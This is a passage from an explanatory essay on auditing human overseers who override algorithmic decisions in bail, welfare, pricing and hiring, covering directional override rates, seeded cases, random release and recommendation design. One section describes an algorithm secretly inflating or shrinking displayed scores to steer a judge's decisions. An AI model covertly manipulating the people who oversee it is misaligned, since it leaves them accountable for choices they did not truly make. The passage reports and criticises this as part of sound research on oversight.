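The one-way and two-way overseers have the same override rate and precision, and both leave 172 errors. But the one-way overseer jails 46 more harmless people and releases 46 fewer harmful ones than the two-way overseer does.

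### What to record

An auditor should count the overrides in each direction separately and divide each count by the number of cases where that override was possible. The one-way overseer changed 12% of the AI's 760 permits and none of its 240 flags. The zero rate for flags is more informative, because 80 of those flags were wrong.

The auditor also needs the precision of each kind of override for each group of people. In the earlier example, 36% of the flags that the overseer added in Group A were right, compared with 22% in Group B. Precision depends partly on how many harmful people a group contains, so the auditor should also estimate the share of misses caught (*a*) and the share of correct permits wrongly flagged (*b*) for each group.

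For every case, the agency should keep the AI's score, the output the overseer saw, the final decision and the name of the person who made it. Without the scores, nobody can check whether a lower threshold would have had the same effect as the overrides. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs along with descriptions of how advisors used them. It also suggests assigning advisors to students at random. In a court, assigning cases to judges at random would help an auditor distinguish a harsh judge from one who sees riskier defendants.

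### Finding the errors that stay hidden

To calculate precision, the auditor has to know which decisions were right, but ordinary bail records show this only for people the court released. One way to learn about the rest is a second reading, in which another person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. The sample has to include both flags and permits, because an auditor who looks only at released defendants who were arrested again will find only misses.

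Second readers make mistakes too. Suppose one has the same hit rate as the AI (80%) and the same false-alarm rate (10%), and errs independently of it. If this person read all 1,000 files, they would disagree with 104 of the AI's permits and 104 of its flags. Only 32 of the disputed permits would be misses, while 72 of the disputed flags would be false alarms, so counting disagreements would wrongly suggest that the AI errs equally often in both directions.

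Seeded cases can help correct this. These are files with known answers that the agency mixes into ordinary work without announcing them, and they show how often the second reader errs. The share of permitted people who are really harmful is then:

(share the reader flags − reader's false-alarm rate) / (reader's hit rate − reader's false-alarm rate)

The reader flags 13.7% of the permits, so the formula gives (13.7 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5.3%, which matches the actual 40 misses. The formula fails if the reader errs more often on the AI's permits than on the seeded files, as will happen if the same people deceive both the AI and the reader.

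Seeded cases can also test overseers directly. Anthropic's planted commands were all dangerous, so they measured only how many misses people caught. An agency worried about one-way correction should also plant wrong flags and count how many the overseer clears. A court could take these from old files on defendants whom the AI would flag but who were released and stayed out of trouble. These defendants won't be typical of those the AI flags, since a judge saw some reason to release them. The agency also has to keep seeded cases rare, because people become more vigilant when harmful cases are common, and it must intercept the overseer's decision on each one before anyone acts on it.

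Only random release shows what blocked people would actually have done. The number of releases needed to estimate the share of false alarms, with 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *p* is the expected share of harmless people and *E* is the margin of error. For the running example:

| People sampled | Expected share harmless | Releases for ±10 points | Harmful people among them | Releases for ±5 points | Harmful people among them |
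|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the AI | 33% | 86 | 57 | 342 | 228 |
| Flagged only by the overseer | 78% | 66 | 14 | 262 | 57 |

Testing the overseer's flags is much safer than testing the AI's, but it is slow. If the court released one in ten of the people whom only the overseer had flagged, it would need about 7,200 cases to reach 66 releases. A trial with ten releases would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Estimating results separately for two groups would take twice as many releases.

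The precision an agency needs depends on how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. If it considers a miss twice as bad, the overrides do more harm than good once over 67% of the people affected are harmless. The true share is 78%, so a margin of error of ten points is just small enough to show that the overrides do more harm than good. If it considers a miss four times as bad, the cutoff is 80%, and even a margin of five points is too wide to show whether the true share is above or below it.

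Few courts could justify freeing 57 harmful people to measure the AI's false alarms. They could exclude the most dangerous defendants or release the others under supervision, but the results would apply only to the kinds of defendants released and the conditions of their release. Random approval is easier to defend when a mistake costs only money. An insurer could pay for a random sample of the scans it was about to refuse and count how many found disease.

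### Setting the AI's threshold to allow for overrides

An agency that knows its overseers will add flags can raise the AI's threshold in advance. Suppose it does so until the AI flags only 5% of harmless people, which lowers the AI's hit rate to 68%. If the overseer still catches half the misses and wrongly flags a tenth of the correct permits, there are 32 misses and 116 false alarms. Total errors fall from 172 to 148, but that is still more than the 120 the AI made alone at its old threshold, because the agency has replaced some of the AI's flags with the overseer's less accurate ones.

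Even this gain disappears if the overseer reads the same facts as the AI and applies a fixed, lower threshold, because the overseer will then restore every flag the AI has dropped. Adjusting a score also won't steer people who pay little attention to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomized field experiment in admissions at a selective American college, with a sample of 19,545. Officers saw each applicant's score from one of two similarly accurate models. A more favorable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

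Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, analyze the opposite situation, in which a person reacts to the score predictably. In one of their examples, a loan manager underestimates high chances of repayment and treats a score of 80% as if it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit can display 94% when the actual chance is 80%, so that the manager decides as if the chance were 80%.

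Adjusting an AI's scores to offset a person's correction causes trouble when the person notices the adjustment. Suppose a cautious judge doubles the odds of harm, so a defendant with a 20% risk (odds of 1 to 4) is treated as if the risk were 33% (1 to 2). The AI can offset this by displaying odds of 1 to 8. A judge who notices will double the odds twice, and the AI will have to halve them again. By its fifth adjustment, the AI displays odds of 1 to 128, or less than 1%, for someone whose risk is 20%. Eventually nearly every defendant has a score close to zero, and the judge can learn almost nothing from the scores.

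Xu and Dean show that if both sides instead anticipate each other from the start, the algorithm will report only a broad range containing the true value. The ranges become broader as the two disagree more about what to do, and in the extreme the algorithm gives everyone the same recommendation. The result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm knows the right decision and that the person has no information of their own. It doesn't show how quickly real overseers would catch on. Xu and Dean also object to secret adjustments on principle, because the judge would remain accountable for decisions that someone else had steered.

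Overseers might lose trust in the AI without detecting any manipulation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who pays less attention to an algorithm after seeing it make more errors. An AI with a higher threshold for flagging people will miss more of those who are harmful, and those are the errors judges hear about.

The closest thing to a field test comes from a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers sometimes packed orders in larger boxes than the algorithm had chosen. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers would switch to larger boxes and adjusted the instructions in advance. In a randomized experiment, these switches fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and average packing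 time fell by 4.5%. But the new algorithm accommodated the workers' habits instead of offsetting them. A bail algorithm could similarly reduce overrides by flagging everyone the judge was going to flag. The drop in packing time is therefore better evidence of improvement than the drop in overrides.

### Giving advice only where it helps

An agency can also change which cases come with a recommendation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theoretical paper *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a mistake is worse for the decision maker if it went against the algorithm's advice. If the blame for a miss doubles when the AI had flagged the defendant, a judge whose threshold is normally 20% will lower it to 11% after a flag. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the algorithm should recommend the cautious action less often, and should make no recommendation when its prediction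 is uncertain. Without a recommendation, the judge's threshold stays at 20%.

The later paper *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024; most recently revised in November 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

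One algorithm made the recommendations that would be most accurate if people always followed them. Another ignored the engineers, whom participants could judge without help, and gave the best advice for the other two roles. Two further versions gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types:

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 69.5% | – |
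| Most accurate when followed | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Most accurate when followed, with gaps | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best for the uncertain roles | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Best for the uncertain roles, with gaps | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The algorithm designed for the uncertain roles was right 72% of the time on its own, compared with 76% for the most accurate algorithm. People still made better decisions with the less accurate algorithm, because they hired the engineers regardless of its advice and used the advice for everyone else. They also overrode it more often, so an auditor who treated a high override rate as a sign of failure would have chosen the algorithm that led to worse decisions.

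The participants had unusually good conditions for this, including a chart of how role and personality determined an applicant's quality and an explanation of their algorithm. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations answered at least one question about their algorithm wrongly, and the benefits were clear only among those who answered every question correctly. Both kinds of mistake also carried the same penalty, so participants had no reason to favor one over the other. Judges who fear blame, however, might ignore even a well-designed recommendation to release.

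McLaughlin and Spiess propose designing such advice for real decisions by learning from people's mistakes. For each kind of case, the designer looks at what people decided without help and checks whether the opposite decision would have been better on average. If so, the algorithm recommends the opposite. Otherwise, it makes no recommendation. If judges detain too many people, it would mostly recommend release. But the designer would need to know how the detained people would have behaved if released, which again requires random releases or a comparison of strict and lenient judges. The method also assumes that people are at least as likely to take advice that corrects a mistake as advice that causes one.

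An agency can avoid that last assumption by testing several sets of recommendations in a randomized trial and keeping, for each kind of case, whichever set led to the best outcomes. This works only if people react to a recommendation the same way whichever set it belongs to. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people responded more to an algorithm's advice when it was scarcer. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to give less advice, but it means that a combination of the best parts of several sets would need its own trial.

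### Reasons and second signatures

Requiring overseers to explain an override, or to get a supervisor's approval, makes overriding take more effort and may prevent the weakest overrides. Suppose a supervisor approves 80% of the good flags that the overseer wants to add and half of the bad ones. Good overrides fall from 20 to 16, bad ones from 72 to 36, and total errors from 172 to 140. If the supervisor instead approves 95% of both kinds, 169 errors remain.

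Existing requirements have a mixed record. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the law's recommendation but still departed from it in roughly half the cases. The mid-Atlantic pretrial officers needed a supervisor's approval but still leaned heavily toward detention. A supervisor who fears the same bad publicity as the officer has little reason to refuse approval.

Approval can also become a formality. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, category managers can override the prices an algorithm sets. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that a second manager approves these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. This manager checks whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's targets, not whether any particular price makes sense.

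If the agency requires reasons for the rarer kind of correction, it makes the imbalance worse. Allegheny County requires approval to dismiss the most serious flags, though De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers still dismissed many of the mistaken ones. The EDPS points out that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. Having to fill in a form gives them another reason to leave a wrong flag in place, so an agency with cautious staff should ask for reasons only when they add flags.

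None of these places introduced its requirement at random, so their records can't show how many overrides it prevented or whether those were the bad ones.

### Making needless caution visible and costly

The judge in the earlier example weighed a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm because the court learned of 95% of the misses and only 20% of the false alarms. If the court learned of half the false alarms, the ratio would fall to 7.6 and the judge's threshold would rise from 5% to about 12%. If it learned of 95% of them, the judge would adopt the 20% threshold that society wants.

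A court could tell a judge how people like those in jail behaved when it released some at random, even though it can't tell which of the people in jail are harmless. A judge who reads that 78% of those released stayed out of trouble has at least some evidence to weigh against newspaper stories about the other 22%.

The feedback has to cover both false alarms and missed cases. The malpractice studies suggest that doctors avoid whichever mistake they expect to be held responsible for, so a court that publicized only false alarms could make its judges too lenient. Those studies are the main reason to expect feedback to work, but they tested removing doctors' liability, not reporting false alarms to people who oversee an AI.

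Limiting the number of overrides would give each one a different drawback, because using it would leave fewer for later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can depart from a standing rule only a fixed number of times. The best policy is to use an override only if it does more good than saving it. With two decisions and one override left, for example, the gain from overriding now must exceed the expected gain from overriding the last decision. The caseworker should wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, but has less reason to wait if the gains are all similar.

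In the running example, a limit of 40 added flags would leave 136 errors instead of 172 if the overseer saved the flags for the strongest cases. Those flags would catch 12 misses and cause 28 false alarms. An overseer who flagged the first 40 people who seemed worrying would be no more accurate than before, and would have no flags left for an obviously dangerous defendant who arrived later.

Pokharel and colleagues found some signs that caseworkers use overrides early in a period. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, override rates peaked on Mondays and near the start of the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could also explain the pattern. The study did not test a cap on overrides, and its model assumes that the caseworker knows how much good each override will do. A frightened judge may badly overestimate that benefit.

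### Limiting the power to override

The best evidence on blocking overrides comes from Zalando, where managers could lower the algorithm's prices but never raise them, a strict form of one-way correction. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm couldn't take into account. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm priced each country separately.

Huelden and colleagues, most of whom worked for Zalando, ran two randomized experiments. They ranked the category managers' overrides by comparing the profit margin predicted at the manager's price with the margin predicted at the algorithm's. The first experiment covered the worse half of the overrides, for about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides for a random selection of these products without telling the managers. Prices rose by 30% and revenue fell by 60%,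 but profit rose by 237%. Some of the products had been losing money at the managers' prices, so the percentage overstates the company's gain.

The second experiment blocked overrides of every quality for about 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking them all had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the better half reduced profit, and blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though the increase was not statistically significant. The managers' one-way corrections were therefore a mixture of good and bad, and the company could partly predict which were which. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where allowing overrides did harm on average, a result that a mixture of good and bad overrides could also explain.

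A court would find this filter harder to build. Zalando can see what each price earns, but a court can see how defendants behave only if it releases them. A filter based on the AI's predictions could also block the most valuable overrides, those in which the judge knows something that contradicts the score.

Zalando's filter selected overrides, not people, so it didn't test whether an agency should reserve the power to override for its most accurate staff. The bail study makes the idea plausible, because it found that some judges beat the algorithm and that their skill persisted. But such people are hard to identify. Suppose an overseer adds 92 flags and the court tests one in ten through random release. With only about nine results, the court's estimate of that overseer's precision would have a margin of error of 27 percentage points, so many overseers would keep or lose the power to override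 through luck.

People may also evade the limits. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting, describes Amazon planning documents that called for tracking and then restricting warehouse managers' overrides of staffing software. The documents also mentioned managers hiding hours by editing time records. Amazon disputes the report's premise.

An agency that limits override power should decide on limits separately for each direction of change. The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' mammography study were right in 94% of the decisions they changed to "healthy" but in only 27% of those they changed to "suspicious". Their combined precision, 76%, does not show this difference.
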